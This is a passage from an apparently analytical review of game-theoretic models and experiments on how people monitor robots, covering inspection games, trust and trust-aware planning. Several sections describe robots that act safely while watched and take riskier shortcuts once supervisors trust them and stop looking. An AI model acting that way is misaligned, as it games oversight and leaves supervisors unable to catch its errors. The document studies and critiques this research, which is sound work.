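Game theorists had studied a similar problem since the 1960s, when they began to analyse arms control. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is obeying a rule they would gain by breaking. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) lists tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution among the applications.

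In the ordinary version, the players choose at the same time and the only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that both choose at random. Inspection and non-compliance then both "occur with positive probabilities" (*Inspection and crime prevention*, 2013). The inspector inspects just often enough to make the other player indifferent between complying and breaking the rule, and that player breaks the rule just often enough to make the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

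For the delivery robot, simple arithmetic gives the mixed equilibrium. Let p be the chance that the robot takes the risky plan. A supervisor who can only check plans is indifferent when

0.95(1 − p) + 1.835p = 20p,

which gives p = 0.05. If the supervisor can only watch the execution, the equation is 8(1 − p) + 9.5p = 20p, and p is 0.43. The robot takes more risks in this case because watching is expensive, so the supervisor needs a stronger reason to bother.

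Sengupta and colleagues reject this equilibrium because a robot that sometimes takes the risky plan cannot guarantee safety for every supervisor. That is a good reason to want a different outcome, but it does not show that the robot will behave differently. The risk goes away when the rules of the game change so that the supervisor commits to a monitoring strategy first and the robot responds to it.

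*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) uses the term leadership for an inspector who announces a strategy and is bound by it. Von Stengel shows that the inspector should commit to the same inspection probability as in the mixed equilibrium, and that the other side then obeys the rule every time. At exactly that probability, the other side is indifferent between obeying and breaking the rule, so a cautious inspector inspects slightly more often. The trust boundary is the same solution applied to a robot instead of a tax evader.

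| | Supervisor can only check plans | Supervisor can only watch the execution |
|---|---|---|
| How often the supervisor must look | 43% | 33% |
| Supervisor's average cost with commitment | 0.40 | 2.62 |
| How often the robot takes the risky plan without commitment | 5% | 43% |
| Supervisor's average cost without commitment | 0.99 | 8.65 |

The supervisor looks equally often with and without commitment, and the robot does equally well either way. The supervisor does better with commitment because looking then prevents the risky plan altogether.

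Keeping such a commitment is hard, because once the robot is playing safe, every look wastes the supervisor's time. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show why committing to a wasteful move can help. One player chooses up or down, and the other chooses left or right. Up is always worth one point more than down to the first player, so the second player expects up and plays left, and the first player gets 1 point. If the first player can commit to down, the second switches to right and the first gets 2. The first player does better still by committing to toss a coin weighted slightly towards down, which earns nearly 2.5 points on average.

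A student with papers to grade will be tempted to skip the wasted looks. If the robot's software takes this into account, the game reverts to the mixed equilibrium. Von Stengel's inspector avoids the temptation by using a "roulette wheel" or other random device whose probabilities the other side can verify. The student could use a timer that goes off at random and records whether anyone responded.

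It is hard to tell from compliance alone which version of the game people are playing. According to the book chapter *Inspector Leadership*, those under inspection behave legally in the vast majority of cases. That fits both a committed inspector and a mixed equilibrium where checking takes little effort, in which the robot would play safe 95 per cent of the time.

### What the robot has to know

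The model is meant for a single encounter between a supervisor and a robot with no shared history. The robot can't have learned the monitoring share from experience, so someone has to tell it, and it needs a reason to believe them. The robot chooses its plan based on its estimate of the share. If the student watches 40 per cent of the time but the robot estimates 25 per cent, it takes the risky plan.

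The boundary is a probability of watching a delivery, and the student can safely turn it into 20 minutes an hour only if the robot can't tell which 20 minutes. If the student watches from the start of the hour and then turns to grading, the robot can wait for the grading to start before taking risks. Von Stengel analyses an inspector with a fixed number of inspections over a longer period. If the inspector commits to a strategy in advance, the other side obeys as long as any inspections remain, and breaks the rule at every opportunity once they run out. A student who plans to watch for 20 minutes should therefore keep the robot from tracking how much of that time has been used.

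Over repeated deliveries, the robot can both learn and influence the share. Zahedi and colleagues raise the possibility that a robot could act safely until its supervisor stops watching, then take a risk when the stakes are high. They leave that problem to future work.

Finally, the robot has to respond rationally. Near the boundary the two plans are worth almost the same to it, so a small error in its calculation could change which one it chooses. Sengupta and colleagues suggest that their strategies could also help supervise people or other agents, but note that the model would then have to allow for irrational behaviour and limited ability to calculate.

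### Which robots fit the model

The model applies to a robot if its software weighs the cost of each plan against the chance that somebody will stop it, and if it has some information about how often people look. A shared or rented robot with a general-purpose planner could meet these conditions, and so could a ride-sharing car. A system that learns by trial and error might come to meet them without anyone specifying its payoffs, if people penalised its shortcuts only when they were looking.

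This model does not apply to a robot that runs the same program whether or not anyone is in the room. Watching can't deter such a robot, so the sampling models are a better guide.

Even for a robot that fits the model, adjusting the penalty in its planner may be better than adjusting the supervisor's time. An employer can't easily double the penalties an employee faces, but a robot's designers choose the penalty in its planner. Raising it from 20 to 40 would save the student 12 minutes of watching in every hour.

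## Experiments in which watching a robot competes with paid work

In the coffee-and-parcel example, a supervisor who knows the robot's payoffs can work out that watching for just under 20 minutes an hour is enough. Zahedi and colleagues ran two experiments to see how close people come to that figure when other work pays better than watching. They concluded that people can't find the best strategy by themselves and would benefit from software that recommends it. On average, the students without such advice missed the best strategy, but they had only a few rounds to find a hidden threshold, and the penalty for guessing too low was far larger than for guessing too high.

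### Splitting an imagined hour

Zahedi describes the paper-grading study most fully. After a pilot with four people, the researchers recruited 32 engineering graduate students, aged 20 to 40, from their own university. Each student read a page of instructions before dividing an hour between grading papers and watching a robot. In pretend money, grading paid $1 a paper, for up to 200 papers an hour, and a student who watched too little faced a $200 fine if the robot did something bad.

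The instructions warned students that the robot might choose a cheaper and riskier plan if they spent too little of the hour watching it, but did not specify how much was enough. In each of five trials, students chose how long to watch and then saw how much money that choice would earn. The robot did not react to earlier trials, so the threshold stayed at 19.62 minutes.

In the first trial, 18 students watched longer than necessary, 9 watched too little and 5 came close to the 20-minute threshold. Sengupta and colleagues think the five calculated the threshold from the payoffs on the page. There are reasons to doubt this. The researchers describe showing students their own payoffs, but the threshold depends only on the robot's payoffs. Twenty minutes is also a natural guess, because it is a third of an hour. If all 32 students had picked a number at random, about three would have landed within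 three minutes of the threshold.

### How the choices drifted

In the first two of the five trials, the students' choices ranged from not watching the robot at all to watching it for the whole hour. In the last two, few watched for less than a quarter of the hour or more than three-quarters.

The researchers have changed how they describe these choices. In 2019 Sengupta and colleagues wrote that the late choices "clustered around the optimal decision boundary". Their 2021 workshop paper kept that wording but added that people can hardly find the best strategy without earlier experience of the robot. In a later version of the paper, Zahedi and colleagues described the choices only as more densely clustered. They also found a statistically significant difference between the final trial and the optimum (p = 0.0052), which means that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Both descriptions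 can be true, because a cluster that runs from 15 to 45 minutes includes the threshold but has its middle at 30.

The size of the gap matters more than its statistical significance. A p value of 0.0052 with 32 people implies that the average choice was about half a standard deviation from the threshold. If the standard deviation was nine minutes, a guess based on the range of the late choices, the average choice was about four minutes from the threshold. Under the instructions, a student who chose four minutes too many would lose about $14 in grading pay, while one who chose four minutes too few would be fined $200.

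The feedback may have made extra watching seem to cost students even less. A student who watches for 20 minutes and grades for 40 should earn about $133, but according to Zahedi the feedback could show as much as $173.84. Multiplying the supervisor's payoffs in the model by ten and adding $200 gives exactly that amount, and the same formula fits the lowest amount in the feedback, $0. Under this formula, a student who watches for the whole hour still earns $120, and each unnecessary minute of watching costs $1.33 instead of $3.33. If the formula is right, students who watched too much had less reason to cut back than the instructions suggested.

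Zahedi also used survival analysis, which studies how long it takes for an event to happen, to examine when students first made a choice within 0.05, or three minutes, of the optimum. After the fourth trial, about 45 per cent of the students had still not done so. Zahedi sees this as a low success rate, but more than half had succeeded at least once. The measure is generous in counting 17 minutes as a success, because that is too little time to keep the robot on the safe plan.

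### Cautious students and explorers

The students used the feedback differently. Five earned a lot in every trial. They began on the safe side of the threshold, reduced their watching in small steps and stayed close to what had worked. Another 15 earned a lot on average, but their earnings varied widely because they tried watching much less and sometimes lost heavily when the robot took the risky plan.

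Zahedi takes the second group as evidence that people tend to watch too little. In the first trial, however, twice as many students watched too much as too little. Students who want to find a hidden threshold also have to drop below it at some point. Sengupta and colleagues add that the students may have taken risks they would avoid if they could lose real money or damage their reputation.

Thirty students explained how they had chosen. Twelve recognised the task as an optimisation problem, and the others relied on trial and error. Engineering graduates are probably quicker than most people to see a problem this way, so a broader sample might do worse.

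The researchers also asked whether the students would follow an optimal strategy provided by software. Of the 31 who answered, 24 said yes, significantly more than half (p = 0.003). Three would use it only as a suggestion or a check, one only for large problems, and one only if the developer had a strong background in mathematics. One answered "no" and one "maybe". The wording probably encouraged agreement, because it described the strategy as optimal, whereas supervisors in real life have to judge whether the advice is good.

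### Ten steps out of 29

In the second experiment, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the imagined hour with a short task that 26 students carried out. The students followed a robot's delivery on a grid map by clicking from one step to the next. The safe plan took 29 steps and the risky one 22. At any step, a student could stop watching and label images for points, but could not go back to watching in that round. Each student played seven rounds. The researchers set the threshold at ten because just under a third of 29 steps is 9.5.

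Thirteen of the students were told that ten steps was the minimum for safe behaviour and that they were free to ignore this advice. The other 13 received no advice. Everyone knew that the robot adjusted its behaviour to how long they watched. Each student received $5, plus 60 cents for every 100 points.

Labelling earned 200 points multiplied by the fraction of steps left. A student who stopped watching too early lost 200 points when the robot took the risky plan. The robot could also take the risky plan in the next round, in which case the student lost another 40 points even after watching for long enough in that round. The table leaves out this 40-point penalty. Its totals follow from the published scoring rules, and the total for nine steps also appears in a sample screen.

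| Steps watched | Points from labelling | Fine | Total for the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | −200 | 0 |
| 5 | 166 | −200 | −34 |
| 9 | 138 | −200 | −62 |
| 10 | 131 | 0 | 131 |
| 15 | 97 | 0 | 97 |
| 20 | 62 | 0 | 62 |
| 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Below the threshold, watching the robot for longer leaves the student worse off, because they give up points they could have earned by labelling and are still fined. A student who watches for nine steps does worse than one who never watches.

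Averaged over all seven rounds, the two groups' watching times differed significantly (p = 0.0145), and the advised students stayed closer to ten steps. In the final round, the unadvised students' choices still differed significantly from the optimum (p = 0.004), but the advised students' choices did not (p = 0.279).

Zahedi added an equivalence test to check whether the difference was small enough to ignore, because a non-significant difference does not show that two things are the same, especially with only 13 people. Zahedi had set the limits at 2.5 steps either side of the optimum. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the advised group's distance from the optimum ran from 1.3 steps below it to 2.4 steps above, so the group passed the test.

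Those limits give equal weight to two very different mistakes. Watching for two steps too many loses 14 points, while stopping two steps too soon loses about 186, even without the later penalty. The interval implies that the group's average was between 10 and 11 steps, with a standard deviation of nearly 4. With thirteen people, both figures are possible only if at least one person stopped before step ten, so someone in the advised group watched too little even in the last round, with the answer on the screen.

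The printed t values contain an error. A t value and the sample size together determine the p value, but the dissertation gives the same t value, 1.78, for both final-round tests, although their p values are 0.004 and 0.279. A one-tailed test with 13 people must exceed 1.78 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The t value for the group comparison is 1.71, the equivalent cut-off for 26 people. The first experiment's t value is also 1.71, with degrees of freedom that don't fit its 32 participants. Zahedi therefore seems to have printed the cut-offs instead of the results. The p values may still be correct. For the advised group, the confidence interval implies a p value of about 0.3, close to the printed 0.279.

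### Was the optimum there to find?

The researchers infer from both experiments that people cannot discover the best strategy by themselves. This does not follow, because the students without advice lacked the information they needed to work it out. They did not know where the threshold was, and without knowing that, ten steps is not the obvious choice.

A student in the second experiment might think the threshold is equally likely to be at any step from 1 to 29. Watching for one more step would then lower the chance of a 200-point fine by 1/29, which is worth 200/29, or about 6.9 points, but it would also give up the same number of points from labelling. Every choice from no watching to constant watching would therefore have an average payoff of zero in a single round. The 40-point penalty in the next round makes it better to watch more.

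Feedback helps, but a student who tests a lower number risks losing many more points than they could gain. If 15 steps have worked and the student tries 14, success gains 6.9 points in that round and in each one after it. Failure loses 193 points immediately and another 40 in the next round. With five rounds left, trying 14 is worthwhile only if the chance that 14 is below the threshold is less than about 13 per cent. In the last round, that chance has to be less than about 3 per cent. A sensible student may well stay a few steps above the threshold.

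The first experiment gave students a better chance to explore, because the money was imaginary. They could have found the threshold by repeated halving, watching less after a safe delivery and more after a risky one. A student who tried 30 minutes, then 15, then about 22, 19 and 21 would be within about a minute of the threshold on the fifth trial. But under the payoffs in the instructions, two fines would reduce the total for all five trials to about $244, while choosing 30 minutes every time would earn $500. Searching therefore made sense only for students who wanted the best final answer rather than the best total.

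Some students in the paper-grading study, which most finished quickly, may also have misread the instructions. *The influence of rewards on (sub-)optimal interleaving* reports experiments in which people switched between two whack-a-mole games under different reward rules. A few participants missed the best strategy in one scenario, some of them because they had misread the instructions.

The advice in the second experiment gave students the one fact they lacked, the threshold. The result shows that most people will use a threshold when they know it, which is useful to a designer, but it is little evidence of whether they could have calculated it themselves. To test that, researchers could show both groups the robot's payoffs and give only one group the threshold.

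Both experiments measure how people divide their effort between watching the robot and doing paid work, not whether they notice the robot's errors. In the second, a student who clicked ten times without paying attention scored the same as one who studied every move.

### Raising the penalty for looking away

Neither robot experiment varied the fine or the pay for the other work. Farmer, Janssen and colleagues (2017) varied the fine in *Dividing Attention Between Tasks*, which used a task without a robot. Participants typed digits for points and also had to monitor a cursor that drifted at random inside a circle on the other half of the screen. They could see only one task at a time, and had to hold down a joystick trigger to see the cursor and steer it back to the middle. They were fined if the cursor had left the circle while they were typing.

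In the first experiment, 20 students earned 10 points for each correct digit. The penalty was half the points from that spell of typing, all of them, or a fixed 500 points. The cursor drifted either slowly or quickly. The researchers told the students that the scoring would change but did not give them the rules, so the students had to learn the rules from the score shown after each spell.

The students looked away for shorter periods when the penalty was higher. They typed for an average of 4.25 seconds at a time when they could lose half their points, 3.55 seconds when they could lose all of them and 3.11 seconds when they could lose 500. For a typical spell of typing, the 500-point penalty was about ten times the smallest one. An average check took about 1.3 seconds, so the share of time spent monitoring rose from about 24 per cent to 30 per cent. The speed of the cursor's drift had a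 larger effect than the penalty, with students typing for two seconds longer per spell when the cursor moved slowly.

Farmer and colleagues then worked out the best strategy for each student. They measured how fast and accurately the student typed and how long each check took, and calculated the average score for every possible length of typing spell. The chance of finding the cursor outside the circle after typing for T seconds was

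p = exp(−120² / (2(T/0.023)σ²)),

where 120 is the radius of the circle in pixels, 0.023 seconds is the time between movements, and σ is the typical size of a movement. After four seconds, this gives about 1 per cent for the slow cursor (σ = 3) and 19 per cent for the fast one (σ = 5).

| Penalty | Cursor | Students' average score | Best average score | Share of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
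| Half the points | Slow | 2,041 | 2,345 | 87% |
| Half the points | Fast | 1,637 | 1,986 | 82% |
| All the points | Slow | 2,055 | 2,327 | 88% |
| All the points | Fast | 1,608 | 1,944 | 83% |
| 500 points | Slow | 1,799 | 2,045 | 88% |
| 500 points | Fast | 323 | 1,240 | 26% |

The students earned significantly less than the maximum in every condition, but the shortfall was large only with the 500-point penalty and the fast cursor. In that condition, the length of a typing spell could vary by only 0.44 seconds and still earn at least 98 per cent of the maximum, compared with 6.65 seconds with the smallest penalty and the slow cursor. The students aimed for spells almost a second too long and lost most of what they could have earned. Earnings drop even more abruptly in the robot experiments, where the best choice is right next to those that incur the fine.

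The 500-point penalty also had a loophole, because a student who typed for the whole two minutes and never checked would lose the points only once and score higher than with the best strategy of regular checks. The students did not use it. The scoring of the second robot experiment has a milder version of this problem, since never watching scores better than watching for nine steps. Under a fixed penalty, a supervisor who has already missed the threshold has no reason to keep watching.

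### More practice, and a possible error in the optimum

The 20 students in the first experiment had one practice trial per condition and may have needed more time to learn the task. In their second experiment, Farmer and colleagues gave 30 people 20 practice trials that did not count and then 20 that did. Fifteen participants could lose half their points, and the other 15 could lose 500 points. In the trials that counted, the first group typed for 4.06 seconds at a time and the second for 2.66 seconds. According to the model, the best times were 5.89 and 1.82 seconds, respectively.

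People therefore adjusted in the right direction, but not enough. The best times differed by about four seconds, while the actual times differed by only 1.4. Those with the mild penalty looked too often and earned 94 per cent of the best score, while those with the severe penalty looked too rarely and earned 48 per cent. Farmer and colleagues describe their participants as somewhat risk-averse, based mainly on the first experiment, but the 500-point group took too much risk.

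The mild-penalty group may seem too cautious partly because of the formula, which gives only the chance that the cursor is outside the circle when a typing spell ends. Participants were also penalised if the cursor had left and come back, so the true chance of a penalty was up to twice as high. Doubling the chance in the model shortens the best typing spell under the mild penalty from nearly 6 seconds to a little over 4, about what people chose. Under the severe penalty the best length changes much less, and those participants still seem to have looked too rarely.

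### Changing the price of a look

*The cost of monitoring in time-based prospective memory* reports an experiment that directly varied the cost of checking a clock. Participants had to remember to do something at set times and could check the clock whenever they liked. Two groups started with £6 and lost money for each missed response, and one of them also lost money for each look at the clock. A third group received no information about an incentive before the experiment.

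The group that had to pay to check the clock did so much less often than the other two groups. Participants generally checked more often as the set time approached, which is a good way to save checks when people know in advance when the risk will come.

Other experiments varied how much each task was worth. In *Strategic Adaptation to Task Characteristics, Incentives, and Individual Differences in Dual-Tasking*, Janssen and Brumby used an earlier version of the typing and tracking task. According to Farmer and colleagues, people spent longer at a time on the task that the scoring favoured. The best length of time depended on typing speed, since a fast typist gives up more points with each second of watching. *Attention control in a demanding dynamic time-sharing environment* describes similar findings by Wang and colleagues, whose participants adjusted their strategies to the relative rewards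 of several overlapping tasks.

These results support the sampling models' general prediction that people watch less when they give up more by watching, and watch more when a miss is more serious. The results are harder to apply to a robot that plans around its supervisor, because a student who watches less when grading pays better could cross the threshold without knowing it.

### Learning from fines and from lost pay

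Supervisors can notice a fine more easily than the pay they lose by watching the robot too much, because nobody tells them what they would have earned with shorter looks. This difference may affect how the share of time they spend monitoring changes with practice.

In the second experiment by Farmer and colleagues, people who risked losing 500 points shortened their typing spells from 3.06 seconds during practice to 2.66 afterwards. Those who risked half their points hardly changed theirs, from 4.12 to 4.06 seconds, although according to the model, longer spells would have been better. Both groups then stopped searching for a better amount of watching and kept to their strategies for the rest of the 20 scored trials.

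Past penalties also influenced later choices. For the last ten trials, Farmer and colleagues changed everyone's penalty to twice the points from the latest typing spell. Participants who had previously risked half their points cut their spells to 3.43 seconds, while those who had risked 500 points barely changed, at 2.62 seconds. Although both groups now faced the same task and penalty, the first group looked away for about 30 per cent longer at a time.

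Farmer and colleagues suggest that people adapt faster when conditions become harsher than when they become more forgiving. In the paper-grading study, though, many students who had watched too much cut back, perhaps because they saw what each choice earned and had no real money to lose. A supervisor who moves from a dangerous robot to a harmless one may get no such feedback, and could keep watching closely long after it stops being worthwhile.

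## Experiments on trust and the choice to watch over ten rounds

A supervisor who watches a robot too closely might watch it less closely as trust in it grows. In 2022 Zahedi and colleagues found that people who trusted a robot more did watch it less, but trust scores were a poor predictor of what a person would choose in any one round. In 2023 they tested a robot that exploits this tendency to watch less by doing what its supervisor expects until trust is high and then taking shorter routes.

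### Watch the robot or label pictures

In the 2022 study, 62 students each supervised a robot on a grid map for ten rounds, each with an errand such as bringing coffee to a room. Before the robot set off, the student chose either to watch it step by step, with a button to stop it, or to label pictures of animals and objects. After each round, the student rated the robot from 0 to 10 on four questions by Bonnie Muir about predictability, dependability, faith and overall trust. The trust score was the average rating divided by ten, so it ranged from 0 to 1.

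A successful errand earned 100 points, and labelling earned another 100. If the robot failed while the student was labelling, the student lost 200 points but kept the 100 for labelling. A student who was watching could stop a failing robot and earn 50 points.

Let p be the chance that the robot fails. On average, labelling brings

200(1 − p) − 100p = 200 − 300p,

and watching, for a student who stops every failure, brings

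100(1 − p) + 50p = 100 − 50p.

Watching therefore pays only if p is greater than 0.4.

| Chance that the robot fails | Average points from labelling | Average points from watching |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 100 |
| 20% | 140 | 90 |
| 40% | 80 | 80 |
| 60% | 20 | 70 |

The robot may never have failed. Its map differed from the one the students saw, so some of its routes looked impossible or needlessly long to them. But the researchers assumed that the robot's map was correct, in which case every route led to the goal unless a student stopped the robot. The best strategy was then to label in all ten rounds, which earned 2,000 points, twice as many as a student could earn by always watching.

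The students didn't know this, and they were told in the instructions that their "primary responsibility" was to make sure the robot finished its errand. Watching also cost them only ten cents a round, at the rate given in the instruction sheet that Zahedi reproduces (one cent for every ten points, up to a maximum of $2). The main text of the dissertation gives a rate ten times higher, but the sheet's rate fits the $2 maximum exactly.

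### How well trust predicts watching

The correlation between trust and watching was −0.21, so trust accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in the students' choices. Zahedi and colleagues then estimated the chance of watching at four levels of trust. The last column of the table gives estimates from the 2023 experiment.

| Trust score | Chance of watching, 2022 | Chance of watching, 2023 |
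|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 67% | 72% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 63% | 64% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 57% | 52% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 28% | 23% |

Most of the drop comes at the top level. The columns agree, but this is weak confirmation because they probably include many of the same people. Zahedi describes the 2022 study as part of a bigger experiment, and its sample of 62 is exactly the combined size of three of the four groups in the 2023 study.

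The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, a smooth curve in which the chance of watching falls steadily as trust rises. They tested both models on the 12 per cent of choices they had set aside, about 67. The log-likelihood was −43.4 for the four-level model and −44.6 for the curve. This means the models assigned the students' actual choices an average probability (geometric mean) of 52 and 51 per cent respectively, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. A designer could use these models to estimate how often a large group of supervisors will look, but not whether a particular supervisor is looking now.

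The significance test overstates how much information the data provide. The 558 pairs of trust scores and choices include nine from each student, and one student's choices are unlikely to be independent of each other. The reported degrees of freedom, 1,104, are also about twice what 558 pairs allow, though correcting that error alone would leave the correlation significant.

Trust may lead people to watch less, but watching may also lower trust. Students who watched saw the robot take routes that made no sense on their map, while those who labelled pictures only learned afterwards whether it had reached the goal. Each trust level also had a different errand, which may explain some of the difference between levels.

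In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) averaged earlier correlations between trust ratings and eye movements towards the automation and got a result of similar size, −0.31. The average includes only three correlations. Two apparently come from the same 35 people, and the third comes from the six people studied by Muir and Moray (1996) in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. When Lee and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2021 with a simulated pasteurising plant, their results did not match the original. In another study that Patton cites, people could open more information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion, and those with more trust opened it more often. Including that study weakens the average to −0.14.

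The kind of trust may matter too. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments. People looked at the automation less if they trusted its performance, but trust in how it worked or in why someone had built it made no detectable difference. Muir's four questions combine judgements of this sort into one score, which could hide a stronger link between one kind of trust and attention.

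Trust also seems to change faster than behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that made automation more reliable, and found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's use of the automation. Trust depends on the stakes too, and in the driving study by Ebinger and colleagues it averaged 5.72 in a low-risk drive and 3.77 in a high-risk one. The watching rates from a game with ten cents at stake may therefore be a poor guide to how often people watch automation in a factory or a hospital.

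### A robot that waits for trust

Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, built their robot around the idea of an explicable plan, which is one that matches what the supervisor expects. They score a plan π by its distance δ from the expected plan π<sub>E</sub>:

EX(π) = −δ(π<sub>E</sub>, π).

A score of zero means a perfect match, and the score falls as the plan becomes more surprising. The distance is usually a difference in cost.

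One example is a Mars rover supervised by an astronaut. The rover can carry several samples at once, but the astronaut believes it must empty its store before collecting another. The explicable plan for gathering and reporting on two metal samples takes seven steps, including a pointless one in which the rover drops the first sample, which the efficient plan omits. The rover could also explain that its store has room, and the astronaut would then expect the efficient plan.

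Explicable plans, which match what the supervisor expects, are less efficient for the robot, but a supervisor surprised by a different plan may stop the robot. Zahedi and Sreedharan model this trade-off as a Markov decision process, a standard model for choices whose effects carry over into later ones. The states are the four levels of trust, and the robot chooses a type of plan before each task.

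- After an explicable plan, trust rises by one level.
- After an efficient plan that the supervisor didn't watch, trust also rises by one level, because the supervisor learns only that the robot succeeded.
- After an efficient plan that the supervisor did watch, trust falls by one level in the version they tested. The supervisor also stops the robot, which incurs a penalty for not finishing.

If ω is the chance that the supervisor watches at the current level of trust, the average cost of an efficient plan is

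(1 − ω) × (cost of the whole plan) + ω × (cost up to the stop + penalty).

As trust rises, ω falls and the efficient plan becomes less risky. A robot that minimises its total cost over many tasks will therefore accept higher-cost plans early on to make lower-cost ones safer later. Zahedi and Sreedharan varied the watching rates, the weight on future costs and the order of the tasks. In most cases, the best policy was to use explicable plans at the two lower levels of trust and efficient plans at the two higher ones. In the rover example, the best policy uses efficient plans only at the highest level. Its expected cost starting from the lowest trust is 179, compared with 416 for a rover that always does what the astronaut expects.

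For this to work, the robot has to know what the supervisor expects and how much the supervisor currently trusts it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning for robots that work with people, says that learning these expectations takes a lot of effort because people must comment on the robot's behaviour or describe the whole plan they have in mind. Zahedi points out that even a perfectly explicable plan may not raise trust, since a supervisor who expects poor work will not be surprised by it. In the experiment, the robot learned the level of trust from a questionnaire after every round, whereas in the later *When To Seek Help* (2024) the robot has to infer it.

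### Four policies and 79 students

Zahedi and Sreedharan tested the policy on 79 students, using the same choice between watching and labelling. The trust-aware robot switched to efficient routes once the trust score passed 0.5. The other groups had a robot that always took the explicable route, always took the efficient route, or chose between them at random.

The total cost over ten rounds, made up of the robot's plans plus the minutes students spent watching, averaged 156 for the group with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for the group with the always-explicable robot (t = 9.63, p < 0.00001). The printed standard deviations, 41 and 4,045, are too large for that t value. They fit it exactly if the researchers forgot to divide the sum of squared deviations by the number of people minus one, so the test itself is probably right.

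But most of the gap comes from a single errand. The table shows what each route cost the robot.

| Errand | Trust score at which students saw it | Explicable route | Efficient route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the red point | 0 to 0.25 | 8 | 6 |
| Bring coffee to the room | 0.25 to 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Bring coffee to the room (another map) | 0.5 to 0.75 | 17 | 8 |
| Take coffee from room 1 to room 2 | 0.75 to 1 | 500 | 19 |

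On the students' map, the explicable route for the last errand came to only 13 points. The robot's map apparently showed rubble in the way, and clearing or crossing it added a great many points. Six rounds of this errand would account for 3,000 of the 3,170 points. A robot that could explain the obstacle would have no reason to take that route, but the experiment compared only routes.

The total also reflects little of the supervisor's time. Each round of watching took about three minutes and added about 3 to the total, so watching all ten rounds would add only about 30.

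The results for trust are less certain. In the last round, the average trust score was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for the random one and 0.39 for the always-efficient one. The trust-aware robot clearly scored higher than the always-efficient one (p = 0.0008). Its lead over the random robot was significant in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (p = 0.032), but a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.064.

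These averages leave out a large part of the sample. Zahedi and Sreedharan excluded students who had watched in three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of the robot's behaviour. The published test statistics are enough to work out how many people remained in each group.

| Robot's policy | Students recruited | Students kept | Change in trust from first round to last, in standard deviations |
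|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 24 | 18 | +0.84 |
| Always explicable | 18 | 10 | +1.59 |
| Always efficient | 17 | 13 | −0.05 |
| Random | 20 | 11 | −0.05 |

The rule excluded about a third of the students. These probably included some of the highest earners, since labelling paid better than watching. The rule also excluded anyone who had come to trust the robot so much that they hardly looked at it, which is the outcome a trust-building robot is meant to produce.

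The exclusions also weaken the comparisons between groups, because the robot's policy can influence how often people watch and therefore who stays in the sample. The random and always-explicable groups lost about 45 per cent of their members, while the other two lost about a quarter. If the missing students were unusually trusting, leaving them out lowered average trust more in the random group than in the trust-aware group. Reporting the results for all 79 students would show how much the exclusions affected the comparisons.

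Zahedi and Sreedharan suggest that the trust-aware robot earns about as much trust as the always-explicable one, because the rise in trust did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.149). But with only 28 people, the test could easily miss a real difference, and trust rose almost twice as much in the always-explicable group. A similar test also found no significant difference between the trust-aware and always-efficient groups (p = 0.096), except when the researchers removed one possible outlier (p = 0.043).

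They also expect trust in the two robots to even out over a longer period, but their model predicts otherwise. An always-explicable robot reaches the top level of trust within three rounds and stays there. The trust-aware robot loses a level whenever its supervisor looks during an efficient plan. With the 2023 watching rates, it would spend about 57 per cent of rounds at the top level in the long run. Its supervisor would watch in about 37 per cent of rounds, compared with 23 per cent for the always-explicable robot. So in this model the trust-aware robot saves its own effort but takes more of the supervisor's time.

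*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) also addresses this trade-off. It describes some controllers that keep their influence over people by behaving unpredictably, which reduces trust, and others that behave transparently but perform worse. In a user study, the paper's own method earned more trust than the unpredictable controllers, without the transparent controllers' loss of performance.

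### When the robot's map is wrong

Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot's model of its task is correct, so complete trust is harmless because an unwatched robot still reaches its goal. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail. If the robot's model of the rubble is wrong, a supervisor who has stopped watching won't be there to intervene.

Students left the robot unwatched in 28 per cent of rounds at the lowest level of trust and in 77 per cent at the highest. If the robot's map were wrong in one round out of 100 at every level of trust, raising trust from the lowest level to the highest would nearly triple the number of errors that happen with nobody watching.

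The trust-aware robot behaves much like the one Sengupta and colleagues warned of, which acts safely only until people stop watching. Its policy is acceptable because the efficient route also reaches the goal, but we can be only as sure of that as we are of the robot's map.

Zahedi defines trust as appropriate when the supervisor's estimate of the robot's chance of success equals the actual chance. This is a sensible target, but the formula calculates the actual chance from the robot's own model, so a robot with a wrong map would aim for the wrong level of trust.

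The proposed remedy is for designers to make the robot allow for a small chance that it will fail when nobody is watching, which would bring a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust. The robot might then do better to stop short of winning the supervisor's complete trust, so that the supervisor keeps watching. Zahedi and Sreedharan compare this to the robot's uncertainty in the off-switch game.

The penalty needed to make the robot prefer less trust depends on how likely it thinks an error is. Suppose moving from the third level of trust to the top saves the robot 9 points a round, and the chance of error is again one in 100. The move raises the share of unwatched rounds from 48 to 77 per cent, which adds 0.0029 unwatched errors per round. The robot would do better with less trust only if the penalty for such an error exceeded 9/0.0029, or about 3,100 points. If the robot put the chance of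 error at one in 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed about 31,000 points. A robot that considers an error impossible would seek complete trust whatever the penalty.

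## Simulator experiments on monitoring automation alongside other tasks

The robot experiments recorded whether students chose to watch, but showed little about how well they noticed mistakes. Flight-simulation experiments measure this directly, because researchers decide when the automation fails and count the failures people catch. People with other work to do often miss failures when the automation is highly reliable. Researchers disagree about whether to call this complacency.

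### Three tasks on one screen

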